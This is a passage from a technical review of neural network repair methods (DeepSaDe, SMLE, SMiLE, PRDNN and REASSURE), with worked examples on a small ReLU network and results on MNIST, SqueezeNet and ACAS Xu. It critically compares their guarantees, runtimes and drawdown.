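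| Task | Hidden layer sizes | Rule satisfied, baseline | Performance, DeepSaDe / baseline | Training time in seconds, DeepSaDe / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | 50, 50, 14 | 93.5% | Squared error 38.4 / 30.5 | 102,341 / 227 |
| Loans | 50, 30, 10 | 100% | Accuracy 80.0% / 80.2% | 447 / 45 |
| Music | 50, 30, 10 | 99.97% | Accuracy 80.1% / 82.5% | 6,580 / 101 |
| Digits | 50, 50, 10 | 88.0% | Fully correct 6.6% / 23.9% | 227,928 / 3,215 |
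| Sushi | 25, 25, 10 | 100% | Fully correct 11.1% / 4.1% | 17,586 / 298 |

The baselines could score well on test examples and still be unsafe. Goyal and colleagues used Marabou to look for violations near each example, letting every feature vary by up to a tenth of its range. They found violations near 97% of the examples for expenses, 42% for music and 0.2% for loans.

The differences in accuracy on loans and music are not statistically significant. For expenses, about 85% of the examples in the data set break one of the rules, so a method that satisfies the rules cannot fit much of the data. The performance figures count only test examples whose true labels satisfy the rules. It is less clear what the hidden layers contribute, because SaDe's linear model had reached 80.8% on 793 songs with the same rule.

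DeepSaDe's apparent win on sushi is no evidence that it learned people's tastes, because its network must predict the same ranking for everyone. The network has 16 outputs, one for each pairing of a sushi with a position, and a positive output means that the sushi takes that position. The rule requires exactly one positive output per sushi and per position, for every input in the box. If two people received different rankings, then somewhere on the path from one person's input to the other's, some sushi's positive output would have to fall to zero. At that point, another of that sushi's outputs would already have to be positive. Because outputs change continuously, both would have been positive just before, which the rule forbids. The 11.1% is therefore the score of one fixed ranking, which Goyal and colleagues don't mention. The same would be true of any continuous network that obeyed the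 rule throughout the box, so the fault lies in the encoding of the rule, not in the solver.

### Is it 500 times slower?

Tao and Thakur write that DeepSaDe can take 500 times as long as regularised training. That figure is the rounded upper limit of the range Goyal and colleagues give, 10 to 500 times "across use cases". The largest ratio they measured was about 450, for expenses. Against the other regularised baselines, the ratio was about 10 for loans, 34 to 65 for music and 59 for sushi.

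These ratios understate the slowdown per pass over the data, because DeepSaDe often made fewer passes than the baseline. For expenses it made five and the baseline ten, so each pass took about 900 times as long. Training took about 28 hours for expenses and 63 for digits, on networks with little more than a hundred hidden neurons. Goyal and colleagues suggest reducing the training time with an approximate MaxSMT solver and tighter bounds.

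### A linear map on a box

The size of the solver's problem depends on the width of the last hidden layer, the copied features and the number of outputs, but not on the depth of the network. This makes DeepSaDe feasible, but the last layer must satisfy the property on the whole IBP box, which tends to widen with depth. A wider box forces the layer's weights closer to zero. In the extreme case, the weights are all zero and the output is constant, which satisfies many properties but is useless for prediction.

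Better hidden layers can avoid this. In the running example, one hidden neuron that computes ReLU(0.8 − x) would be enough. Its range is [0, 0.3], and adding it to −0.8 gives −x up to x = 0.8 and −0.8 for larger x. That network satisfies the formula and keeps the original outputs wherever they were correct. But DeepSaDe trains the hidden layers on prediction error alone, and that loss has no term that favours a small box or features that make the property easier to satisfy.

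Goyal and colleagues do report a sign of adaptation. In a two-dimensional plot of the inputs to the last layer, Beatles songs cluster more tightly than in an unconstrained network. However, those inputs include the artist feature, copied directly from the network's input, and that feature alone could produce the clustering.

### Successors

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024), the closest successor to DeepSaDe, also corrects the last layer over a box, but it trains the box's limits. It adds two simple models that compute a lower and an upper limit for each input to the last layer, and the network clips those inputs to the limits. The limits can depend on the network's input. A proof then needs only the limits and the last layer, so the rest of the network can be of any size or type.

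In the running example, the limits could be the constants [0.4, 0.8] for the first neuron and [0, 0] for the second. With the original output weights, the network then computes −x up to x = 0.8 and −0.8 above that. This is the same function on [0.5, 1.5] as the network with the single neuron ReLU(0.8 − x) computes.

SMLE uses mathematical programming instead of SMT. After each gradient step, one program searches for a strong violation inside the box and another makes the smallest change to the last layer that removes it. When ordinary training ends, SMLE repeats this until no violation is left. The guarantee holds only if this final loop succeeds, as it did for every model in the study. The finished networks took about twice as long as ordinary ones to make a prediction.

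Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) extend the method in *SMiLE* to rules that compare two inputs, such as "a higher dose never lowers the predicted risk". They know of only two earlier general frameworks with full guarantees, DeepSaDe and SMLE, and both handle only rules about one input at a time. They found that correcting the last layer alone was ineffective for rules about two inputs, so the new version also adjusts the clipping limits. This is the most direct evidence that DeepSaDe's restriction to one layer can be too tight.

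All the SMiLE models reached zero violations. In one test, a network had to recognise zeros in MNIST, and its score could not move by more than a set amount when each pixel changed by up to 0.1. The SMiLE network was provably correct on 90.6% of test images, compared with 99.0% for CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that aims at robustness around the training images. Over several such tests, SMiLE took about half as long to train on average. The two studies do not compare SMLE or SMiLE directly with DeepSaDe, so they do not show how much time the change of solver saves.

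Other recent work removes the solver from the training loop. In *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025), Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues build an output layer that gives zero probability to forbidden outputs, such as positions inside a building when the network predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The allowed region can have holes and separate parts. The layer divides it into simple pieces once, before training, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of output dimensions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies certified training to a problem in control theory. It divides the input domain into cells and trains on bounds for each cell, and a loss of exactly zero proves the property. When the controller was given in advance, this worked for systems with up to five dimensions.

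## PRDNN: linear programming on a network with two sets of weights

A linear program is enough to repair the output layer, because no ReLU follows the unknown weights and changing them cannot move the bends in the network's function. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, gives any other layer the same two advantages. It first turns the network into one with two sets of weights. One set determines which neurons are active and stays fixed, while the repair changes only the other set.

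### The two roles of a weight

The obstacle in the hidden layers is that a weight sets both the slope within a region and where that region ends. Suppose the second neuron's weight in the running example rises from 1 to 2. The neuron then computes ReLU(2x − 1), so the boundary where it becomes active moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Where both neurons are active, the output changes from −1 to −x + (2x − 1) = x − 1, so the slope changes from 0 to 1.

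Sotoudeh and Thakur call this "coupling", and it is why repairing a hidden layer needs case splits. For the input x = 0.9 and a second weight w, the output is −0.9 + ReLU(0.9w − 1), which stays at −0.9 until w reaches about 1.11 and then rises. An SMT solver has to split into cases at each bend of this kind.

### Two channels

A decoupled network consists of two copies of the original network, called channels, which receive the same input:

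- The activation channel is the original network. It determines which neurons are active, and the repair never changes it.
- The value channel computes the output. Each of its neurons has a partner in the activation channel. If the partner is active, the value neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Otherwise it outputs 0.

The sign of a value neuron's own sum therefore does not affect whether the neuron passes that sum on. If its partner is active and its sum is −1, the neuron outputs −1, whereas a ReLU would output 0.

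Now the second weight can rise from 1 to 2 in the value channel alone. The activation channel is unchanged, so the second neuron still becomes active at x = 1. The output is −x up to that point and x − 1 beyond it, so it now jumps from −1 to 0 at x = 1.

The construction also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, for which the value neuron uses the tangent line at its partner's input. If the partner receives −1, for instance, the value neuron turns its own sum z into about −0.76 + 0.42(z + 1). ReLU follows the same rule, since its tangent is either the line z or the constant 0.

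Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, had already patched an ACAS Xu network over infinite regions using a generalisation of ReLU networks that they called Masking Networks. That version relied on an SMT formulation, whereas the 2021 method needs only a linear program.

### Why point repair becomes a linear program

Decoupling alone does not change what the network computes. Both channels start with the same weights, so each value neuron in the first layer receives the same sum as the matching activation neuron. A tangent line equals its curve at the point where they touch, so the two neurons also have the same output. The same argument applies to each later layer.

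For a fixed input, the output is linear in the weights of any one value layer. When only the weights of layer j in the value channel change, every value neuron keeps the same line, because the activation channel does not depend on these weights. The values entering layer j are also fixed, so the layer's sums are linear in its weights. Each later layer applies fixed weights and fixed lines to what it receives, and a chain of linear functions is linear. If two layers change, their weights multiply each other, and the output is no longer linear in the weights.

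Let Δ be the list of changes to the chosen layer, and let J be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each of the layer's parameters at input x. Then

N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + JΔ.

For an ordinary network, this is a first-order approximation that is reliable only for small changes, but for a decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size.

Point repair now takes three steps:

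1. For each listed input, compute the output N(x) and the Jacobian J.
2. Write the requirement on the output as linear inequalities on N(x) + JΔ.
3. Find the smallest Δ, in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, that satisfies all the inequalities.

The linear program has one unknown for each parameter in the layer, plus a few auxiliary unknowns for the norm, and one row for each inequality. Requiring a particular label out of nine takes eight inequalities per image, so 752 images need about 6,000 rows, which a modern solver can handle easily.

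Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this on the running example with a different requirement: the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. They keep the first neuron's bias at zero. With w₁ and w₂ for the changes to the two hidden weights and b₂ for the change to the second bias, the conditions are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5w₁ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + b₂ ≤ 0.

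The smallest ℓ1 solution is w₁ = 0.6, w₂ ≈ 1.13 and b₂ = 0. Both outputs are then correct, at −0.8 and −0.2. The output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, which lies between the two inputs.

### From points to regions

Changing the value channel's weights also does not move the linear regions. Within one region of the original network, every neuron in the activation channel keeps the same state, so each neuron in the value channel applies the same line for every input. The repaired network is therefore still linear on that region, whatever its new value weights are.

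A linear function maps every point of a polytope to a weighted average of the outputs at its vertices. If those outputs all lie in the allowed polytope Q, so do the outputs for the rest of the polytope, which makes it enough to check the vertices. PRDNN therefore cuts the input region P along the boundaries of the linear regions and collects the vertices of all the pieces, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. It then solves a point repair problem for them.

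In the running example, the boundary at x = 1 cuts [0.5, 1.5] into two pieces, so the key points are 0.5, 1, 1 again and 1.5. The input 1 appears twice because the output can jump there, and the lines on both sides have to end at an allowed value. If b₁ is the change to the first bias, the four outputs are:

| Key point | Output after the change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5w₁ − b₁ |
| 1, from the left | −1 − w₁ − b₁ |
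| 1, from the right | −1 − w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂ |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5w₁ − b₁ + 1.5w₂ + b₂ |

(The paper's worked example prints the left-hand condition for both copies of 1, but its appendix gives the rule used here, and the answer is the same.)

All four outputs must lie between −0.8 and −0.4. The left-hand condition at 1 requires w₁ + b₁ ≤ −0.2, and the condition at 0.5 requires 0.5w₁ + b₁ ≥ −0.1. Subtracting the second from the first gives w₁ ≤ −0.2. The smallest solution changes only the first weight, by Δ = −0.2. The outputs become −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, and the property holds on the whole interval without a verification run.

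This repaired network happens to have no jump. It computes the same function as the ordinary network with a first weight of 0.8, because lowering that weight from 1 to 0.8 does not move the first neuron's boundary at x = 0. In general, putting the repaired weights into an ordinary network does not give the same function, and Sotoudeh and Thakur leave the problem of converting a repaired network back into an ordinary one to future work.

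### What the guarantee covers

PRDNN is sound, minimal and complete for changes to one layer of the value channel. If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer can satisfy the specification, and an engineer can try another layer.

But the decoupled network has a different architecture from the original, and its repairs form a different class. The running example has two minimal repairs in the ordinary network, and only one of them also works in the decoupled network. The other raises the second bias from −1 to −0.8, which works in the ordinary network because it moves the bend from 1 to 0.8. In the value channel the bend stays at 1, so the left-hand line still falls to −1.

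The minimum change can also be larger for the decoupled network, which needs an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 to the hidden layer to satisfy the property on the interval, compared with about 0.053 for the ordinary network. In the decoupled network, only the first neuron is active between 0.5 and 1, so its weight alone determines the slope, which has to change by 0.2. In the ordinary network, changes to the second neuron can help by moving the bend to the left.

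Some specifications can be met by repairing the ordinary network but not the decoupled one. Tao and colleagues note that this happens when three inputs lie in the same linear region but need outputs that do not fit on one line. Suppose the running example must output −0.2, −0.5 and −0.5 at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In the ordinary network, raising the second bias to −0.5 achieves this by moving the bend to 0.5. The decoupled network stays linear between 0 and 1 however the value channel is changed, so it cannot produce these outputs.

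This explains an apparent contradiction. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) lists PRDNN as incomplete, although Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that it finds a repair whenever one exists for the chosen layer. Their completeness theorem is correct, but it covers only repairs within the decoupled class.

Fu and Li have two further objections. The first is that the repaired network loses continuity. A jump inside P does not violate the property, since the outputs on both sides are allowed. Outside P, nothing limits the size of a jump, so two almost identical inputs can receive very different outputs, which is undesirable in a controller. The second objection is that the changes are global, so a repair can alter the output at inputs far from the faulty ones, as it does at x = 10 in the running example.

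The second channel also takes memory. A simple implementation doubles the size of the network, according to Tao and colleagues, although a careful one needs to store only the original weights and the repaired layer.

### Counting the regions

Point repair works with any common activation function, but region repair needs a piecewise-linear one. The tangent line to tanh changes from one input to the next, so a tanh network has no linear regions and therefore no finite list of key points.

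Even with ReLUs, the list of regions can be long, although networks in practice have far fewer than the exponential worst case. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved a much smaller upper bound on the average number at the start of training and found in experiments that the number stays low throughout training. Based on their work, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect on the order of mⁿ regions for a network with m neurons and an n-dimensional input region.

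An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so the estimate, ignoring constant factors, is 90,000 regions for a two-dimensional slice of its input space, which is feasible, and 2.4 trillion for a five-dimensional box, which is not.

PRDNN uses a separate tool, SyReNN, to list the regions. SyReNN's one-dimensional version comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019), which showed how to split a line into the exact pieces on which a network is linear. In the running example, the first neuron's sum, x, is positive at both ends of [0.5, 1.5], so it causes no cut. The second neuron's sum, x − 1, is −0.5 at one end and 0.5 at the other, so SyReNN cuts the interval at x = 1, where the sum is zero.

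Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, extend this to two dimensions. The tool stores each polygon as a list of corners in order around its edge and processes the network one layer at a time:

1. It looks for a neuron whose sum is positive at one corner of a polygon and negative at another.
2. It cuts the polygon along the straight line where that sum is zero, which adds two new corners.
3. When no neuron's sum changes sign within any polygon, it moves on to the next layer.

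On eight two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network's input space, the tool found between 30,769 and 38,965 regions per slice, taking 10 to 13 seconds for each slice, so the estimate of 90,000 was about the right size. In two dimensions, listing a region's corners in order also records its edges. In higher dimensions, the program would have to track faces of every dimension and how they fit together, which Sotoudeh and Thakur found took too much computation.

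The proof of region repair assumes exact corners, but SyReNN uses floating-point numbers and can place a corner slightly wrong. When exact results matter, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using rational arithmetic or a second pass to confirm the first.

Lines and planes can still express useful requirements. For example, an engineer can fix the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds and consider only the intruder's position. Sotoudeh and Thakur demonstrated this by patching an ACAS Xu network in three ways on such slices. They removed isolated pockets of strong-turn advice from areas of weak-turn advice, removed bands of "weak left" behind the aircraft, and made the advice symmetrical between left and right.

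### Repairing an image classifier

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested PRDNN on three tasks in their 2021 paper. For point repair, they used SqueezeNet, an image network with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, cut down to nine ImageNet classes. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs but only 18.6% on 752 "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. One shows a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labelled a sea lion with 99% confidence.

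They repaired each of ten layers separately and compared the results with two fine-tuning runs, which changed all the weights and used different batch sizes. The table gives the drawdown in percentage points:

| Images repaired | PRDNN, best layer | PRDNN, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 and 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
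| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

With up to 400 images, PRDNN repaired every layer. With all 752, it repaired seven layers, proved that two could not be repaired, and ran out of time on one. Fine-tuning also corrected every listed image. A third baseline fine-tuned one layer with a penalty on the size of the change and stopped early. It caused no drawdown, but at most 28% of the listed images were correct afterwards.

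The choice of layer clearly affects drawdown much more than minimality does. Every successful repair was minimal for its layer, yet the worst-layer column includes a drawdown of 58.8 points. This makes it hard to accept Sotoudeh and Thakur's explanation that drawdown is low because the repair is guaranteed to be minimal. Later layers consistently did better in this test, and their paper suggests starting with them when repairing ImageNet networks.

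The figures for the best layer are also somewhat optimistic, because the same 500 or so validation images were used both to choose the layer and to measure the drawdown. The best repair for 752 images took eight and a half minutes, against 82 and 153 minutes for fine-tuning, but finding it meant repairing all ten layers, which took over four hours in sequence and 86 minutes in parallel.

### Repairing digits in fog

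In the next test, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a small MNIST network that was 96.5% accurate on clean digits and about 20% accurate on the same digits in artificial fog. For each chosen digit, they drew a line in the 784-dimensional input space from the clean image to the foggy one and required the correct label at every point on it. The line covers every amount of that fog on that digit. They repaired either the second or the third of the network's three layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network on as many random points from the lines as PRDNN had key points.

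Each cell below gives the drawdown on clean digits, then the generalisation to 10,000 foggy test images, both in percentage points:

| Lines | Key points | PRDNN, layer 2 | PRDNN, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 8.3 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 4.2 |
| 25 | 4,314 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 3.8 / 51.0 | 36.5 / 22.4 |
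| 50 | 8,354 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 4.7 / 55.8 | 85.2 / −8.2 |
| 100 | 16,024 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 3.2 / 60.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 |

With the lower learning rate and 100 lines, fine-tuning gained 14 points more on foggy digits than PRDNN did at its best. Its drawdown was 0.8 points higher than PRDNN's on layer 2 but lower than PRDNN's on layer 3, and it finished in 1.6 seconds. The paper understates this result when it describes fine-tuning's generalisation as slightly better in some scenarios, with higher drawdown. An engineer who mainly wants a classifier that works in fog, and who has a few dozen examples, should probably fine-tune.

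The argument for PRDNN here is that it is more reliable than fine-tuning. It has no learning rate to choose. Fine-tuning with the higher rate failed badly, and with 50 lines it never converged. Fine-tuning also gives no guarantee about the points between its samples. With only ten lines, PRDNN was better on both measures.

Finding the regions took one second for 100 lines. The linear program took 624 of the 656 seconds for layer 2 and 13 of the 18 seconds for layer 3. Layer 2 took longer because it has about ten times as many weights, and so more unknowns to solve for. The experiment left out the first layer because each of its neurons has 784 weights, which would make the linear program very large.

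### Repairing slices of ACAS Xu

The last test was on the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉ and property φ8, which covers a five-dimensional region and allows either of two advisories. PRDNN can handle neither feature directly, so Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the region with ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. At each key point, they required whichever of the two advisories the original network preferred. Any network that satisfies this stricter rule on a slice also satisfies φ8 there.

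The paper describes making this choice separately for each key point, but the proof needs all the corners of a linear region to share one advisory. If "clear of conflict" ranks first at one corner and "weak left" at another, a third advisory can rank a close second at both and first in between. The guarantee therefore depends on first splitting any region where the network's preference changes.

PRDNN repaired all ten slices in 21.2 seconds, of which finding the regions took 1.5 seconds and solving the linear program 7. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the network on 5,466 known violations of φ8 outside the repaired slices, and on as many inputs where the original network was correct:

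| | PRDNN | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violations corrected, out of 5,466 | 5,176 | 5,250 |
| Correct inputs broken, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21.2 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes |

PRDNN's generalisation was therefore 94.69%, with zero drawdown. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations elsewhere, but it increased the number of sampled training points the network got wrong from 3 to 181. The early-stopping baseline came closer to PRDNN's results. When it changed one of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 violations in less than three seconds with a drawdown below 1%, but the network then got between 10 and 50 of its training points wrong.

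The specification is probably a large part of the reason drawdown was zero. It had more than 150,000 key points, and judging by the random sample, the original network was already correct at nearly all of them. The linear program therefore had to preserve that correct behaviour as well as fix the errors.

Only the last layer could be repaired, because the linear program had no solution for any other layer. Changing only the output layer keeps the hidden layers of the two channels identical, so the result is an ordinary network with no jumps. This repair therefore did not need decoupling, and the proof depends on the list of key points.

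### How fair is the comparison with SMT?

Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast these 21 seconds with the SMT-based repair of the same network by Goldberger and colleagues. They say that repair handled only three points in a few days, compared with more than 150,000 key points for PRDNN. Those days went mainly into verifying the property on the full five-dimensional region, which PRDNN did not attempt. Ten flat slices cover none of that region's volume, and the network repaired by PRDNN still violates φ8, since 290 of the known violations remained.

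PRDNN's requirement was also simpler, because it specified one advisory at each point instead of allowing either of two. Both methods ended up changing only the output layer, and a linear program is enough to repair that layer for a list of points.

The SqueezeNet experiment is better evidence of what decoupling adds. Fu and Li say verification-based repair is limited to a few hundred neurons. PRDNN repaired SqueezeNet, a much larger network, for 400 images at once. It could do this by changing any one of ten layers, and the slowest layer took 18 minutes. PRDNN can handle a network of this size because it searches for a different kind of repair, which leaves every boundary between linear regions in place but may make the output jump.

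### Larger networks and more dimensions

Tao and colleagues, including Thakur, rewrote PRDNN in 2023 to compute the Jacobians faster and support GPUs, then tried it on harder problems. They repaired three MNIST networks on 100 foggy digits, this time treated as points. The three-layer network lost 2.1 percentage points of accuracy on clean digits and gained 23.3 on other foggy ones. The two nine-layer networks lost 9.6 and 3.9 percentage points on clean digits and gained 9.2 and 6.6 on other foggy ones. PRDNN ran out of memory when repairing ResNet152 and VGG19, ImageNet networks with 60 million and 144 million parameters, on 50 images.

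Tao and colleagues also tried to approximate regions that PRDNN cannot enumerate. One specification took five foggy images of the digit 8 and required the label "8" for every mixture of seven rotated copies of each image. Each image's mixtures form a polytope, and PRDNN was given 3,187 two-dimensional pieces of these polytopes. The repair took 64 minutes and raised accuracy on other rotated foggy eights by 54 points, with no loss on clean digits, but the full polytopes still contained violations.

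On N₂,₉ they specified 24 five-dimensional boxes, in which the network had to satisfy five safety properties and give the same advisory throughout each box. PRDNN repaired the network in 14 minutes using 1,368 points sampled from the boxes. Outside the boxes, the repaired network satisfied the safety properties at 92.6% of 169,625 previously unsafe inputs and became unsafe at 0.45% of previously safe inputs. Inside the boxes, it still violated the specification between the sample points.

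## REASSURE: a patch network for each faulty linear region

Fu and Li designed REASSURE to avoid PRDNN's jumps and its side effects far from the faulty inputs. It leaves the original network's weights unchanged. For each linear region that contains a violation, it builds a small extra network, called a patch network, and adds its output to the original network's output. The patch network corrects the output inside the region, and its own output fades to zero outside.

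### From a faulty input to its region

REASSURE starts from a known faulty input and records which neurons are active on it. As long as that pattern holds, the sum entering each neuron is a linear function of x, so "this neuron is active" or "this neuron is inactive" is a single linear inequality. Together these inequalities describe the region A:

aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

with one inequality per hidden neuron. This step does not require a list of the other regions.

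In the running example, x = 0.9 violates the property. The first neuron is active there (x ≥ 0) and the second is not (x ≤ 1), so the linear region is [0, 1]. The property covers only [0.5, 1.5], so the part to repair is A₁ = [0.5, 1]. A patch for A₁ does not repair x = 1.2, where both neurons are active and the output is −1. Every input in A₂ = [1, 1.5] violates the property, so A₂ needs its own patch.

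### The smallest correction on one region

The network is linear on A, so Fu and Li look for an affine correction p(x) = cx + d, a linear function plus a constant. A linear program chooses c and d:

minimise H such that, for every x in A, |p(x)| ≤ H and f(x) + p(x) lies in Q.

A may have too many corners to check one by one, but linear programming duality makes this unnecessary. An inequality v · x ≤ w holds throughout A exactly when it follows from multiplying A's own inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them up. These multipliers become extra unknowns in the program, which stays polynomial in size.

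On A₁ the output is −x, which has to rise by at least 0.2 at x = 1, so H cannot be below 0.2. Several corrections achieve H = 0.2, including p₁(x) = 0.4x − 0.2, which leaves the output at x = 0.5 unchanged. On A₂ the only solution with H = 0.2 is the constant p₂(x) = 0.2.

### Fading the correction out

The patch needs a way to tell whether an input is inside A. REASSURE uses a support network, g_A, which outputs 1 on A and 0 a short distance away. Its building block is

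g(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz).

This is 1 when z ≥ 0, 0 when z ≤ −1/γ, and a straight ramp in between. Applying it to the slack bᵢ − aᵢ · x of each inequality gives

g_A(x) = ReLU(g(b₁ − a₁ · x) + … + g(b_m − a_m · x) − m + 1).

Inside A all m terms are 1, so g_A is 1. If x breaks any inequality by 1/γ or more, that term is 0 and so is g_A. The patch network combines this with the correction:

h_A(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g_A(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g_A(x) − K).

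K is an upper bound on |p(x)| over the input domain. Inside A, the K terms cancel, leaving ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which equals p. Where g_A is 0, neither ReLU has a positive input, so the patch outputs 0.

For A₂, p = 0.2 and K can be 0.2, so the patch simplifies to 0.2·g_A. With γ = 10, the correction is 0.2 at x = 1.5, 0.1 at x = 1.55 and 0 from x = 1.6 on.

The parameter γ sets the width of the strip in which the patch fades. A larger γ affects fewer inputs outside the region but makes the fade steeper. With γ = 1,000, the output falls by 0.2 between x = 1.5 and x = 1.501, where the original network was flat. The repaired network is continuous, as Fu and Li promise, but a drop this steep may still be a problem for a controller that cannot tolerate PRDNN's jumps.

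### Two patches that meet

Both regions contain the point x = 1. If REASSURE simply added the two patches, the corrections there would total 0.4 and the output would be −0.6. This output is allowed, but it would violate the property if the upper limit were −0.7.

Fu and Li therefore stitch neighbouring patches together. The first patch applies p₁ to the union of A₁ and A₂, with the larger of the two support values as its switch. The second applies the difference p₂ − p₁ to A₂ alone. On A₂ the two add up to p₂, including at x = 1. With γ = 10 the result is:

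| x | Original output | Repaired output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.65 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.74 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 |

The property now holds on the whole interval, and the output at x = 10 is unchanged, which few of the earlier repairs achieved. The patch also changes the output at x = 0.75, which was already correct, because one affine correction must cover the whole region.

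### Four claimed guarantees

Fu and Li claim that REASSURE is sound, complete, minimal and local.

Locality means that outputs away from the repaired region do not change. It holds once γ is large enough, but Fu and Li leave finding a lower bound for γ to future work, so an engineer has to guess a value and check it.

REASSURE's minimality guarantee applies to the change in the network's function, measured by the largest change in output at any input. It does not cover changes to the weights, and the repaired network can be many times the size of the original. Minimising the change in function is arguably better than minimising the change in weights, since the watermark study showed that a tiny weight change can do a lot of damage. But the theorem compares REASSURE only with networks that are also linear on the region. A network that is not linear there can sometimes achieve the repair with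 a smaller change in function.

Soundness and completeness depend on the linear program. The completeness proof assumes that every faulty region has an affine correction that satisfies the specification. This is true if the whole region A has a single non-empty set Q of allowed outputs. For any q in Q, the correction p(x) = q − f(x) is affine on A because f is, and the corrected output is q everywhere on A. This repair would be crude, but it shows that the program always has a solution in this case.

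### The objection

Tao and colleagues argue that REASSURE is neither sound nor complete. Their counterexample is a network with one input and three hidden neurons:

N₁(x) = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5.

For every x above 2 it outputs 0.5. The specification has three points in that region:

N(2.5) ≤ 0.4, N(3) ≥ 0.5 and N(3.5) ≤ 0.5.

A straight line that satisfies the first two conditions rises by at least 0.1 between x = 2.5 and x = 3, so it reaches at least 0.6 at x = 3.5 and violates the third condition. No affine correction therefore exists, and the proof fails where it assumes one. The network can still be repaired by changing the second neuron's bias from −2 to −3 and the output bias from −0.5 to −1. This moves the bend to x = 3, and the three outputs become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5.

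(Without the third condition, the same network shows the limit of the minimality theorem. On [2, 4], the best affine correction changes some output by 0.2, but a correction that dips only around 2.5 needs just 0.1.)

This shows that REASSURE is not complete for general point repair, although Tao and colleagues accept that it is complete for a single point. The tool would still be sound if it reported "no solution" here, but according to Tao and colleagues it does not notice the conflict and returns an incorrect network.

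The REASSURE paper describes two more ways region repair can fail. If two input polytopes with different requirements cross the same faulty region, REASSURE builds a patch for each, and the patches overlap. If two neighbouring regions have different requirements, the output on their shared boundary may violate both.

The running example illustrates the second of these. Suppose the output must lie in [−0.5, −0.4] on A₁ and in [−0.8, −0.5] on A₂. A constant output of −0.5 satisfies both requirements, but REASSURE solves a separate program for each region and does not require the corrections to agree where the regions meet. The smallest corrections at x = 1 are 0.5 for A₁ and 0.2 for A₂. Adding the patches gives −0.3, which violates both requirements. Stitching them gives −0.8, which satisfies the second requirement but violates the first at x = 1 and just below it. Stitching therefore makes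 the failure milder than Tao and colleagues describe but does not remove it.

The last version of Fu and Li's paper dates from July 2022, the year before the objection appeared, and they do not seem to have replied in print. Tao and colleagues are right about the mathematics, because the title's "sound and complete" holds only under a condition on the specification. That condition is mild when the rule allows the same set of outputs for every input, as in the running example, but more restrictive when the requirement varies from input to input.

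### Tests of the repaired function

Fu and Li tested REASSURE on misclassified MNIST digits, watermark removal, an ImageNet classifier, and HCAS, a collision-avoidance network related to ACAS Xu, where they repaired 87 faulty regions. They report much smaller side effects than with existing methods.

For large networks, the REASSURE paper suggests starting the patch at an intermediate layer. The region then lies in the space of that layer's values, and only later neurons contribute inequalities, which makes the linear program smaller. The correction is also local in that space, so two photographs that look different but produce nearly the same values at that layer get nearly the same correction.

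An independent test gave mixed results. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, repaired a controller for a prosthetic ankle, a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They compared REASSURE with their own method, which uses a mixed-integer solver to change one layer, under three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Violations repaired, REASSURE / Majd | Safe inputs broken, REASSURE / Majd |
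|---|---|---|
| The ankle angle stays below a fixed limit | 97% / 99% | 0% / 0.09% |
| The angle changes by only a small amount per time step | 19% / 98% | 85% / 0.19% |
| For some thigh angles, the ankle must avoid a range | Infeasible / 93% | Infeasible / 0.11% |

On the first rule, REASSURE took 14 seconds and the other method took 233. But REASSURE changed the controller's outputs more, by an average of 2.3 compared with 1.4.

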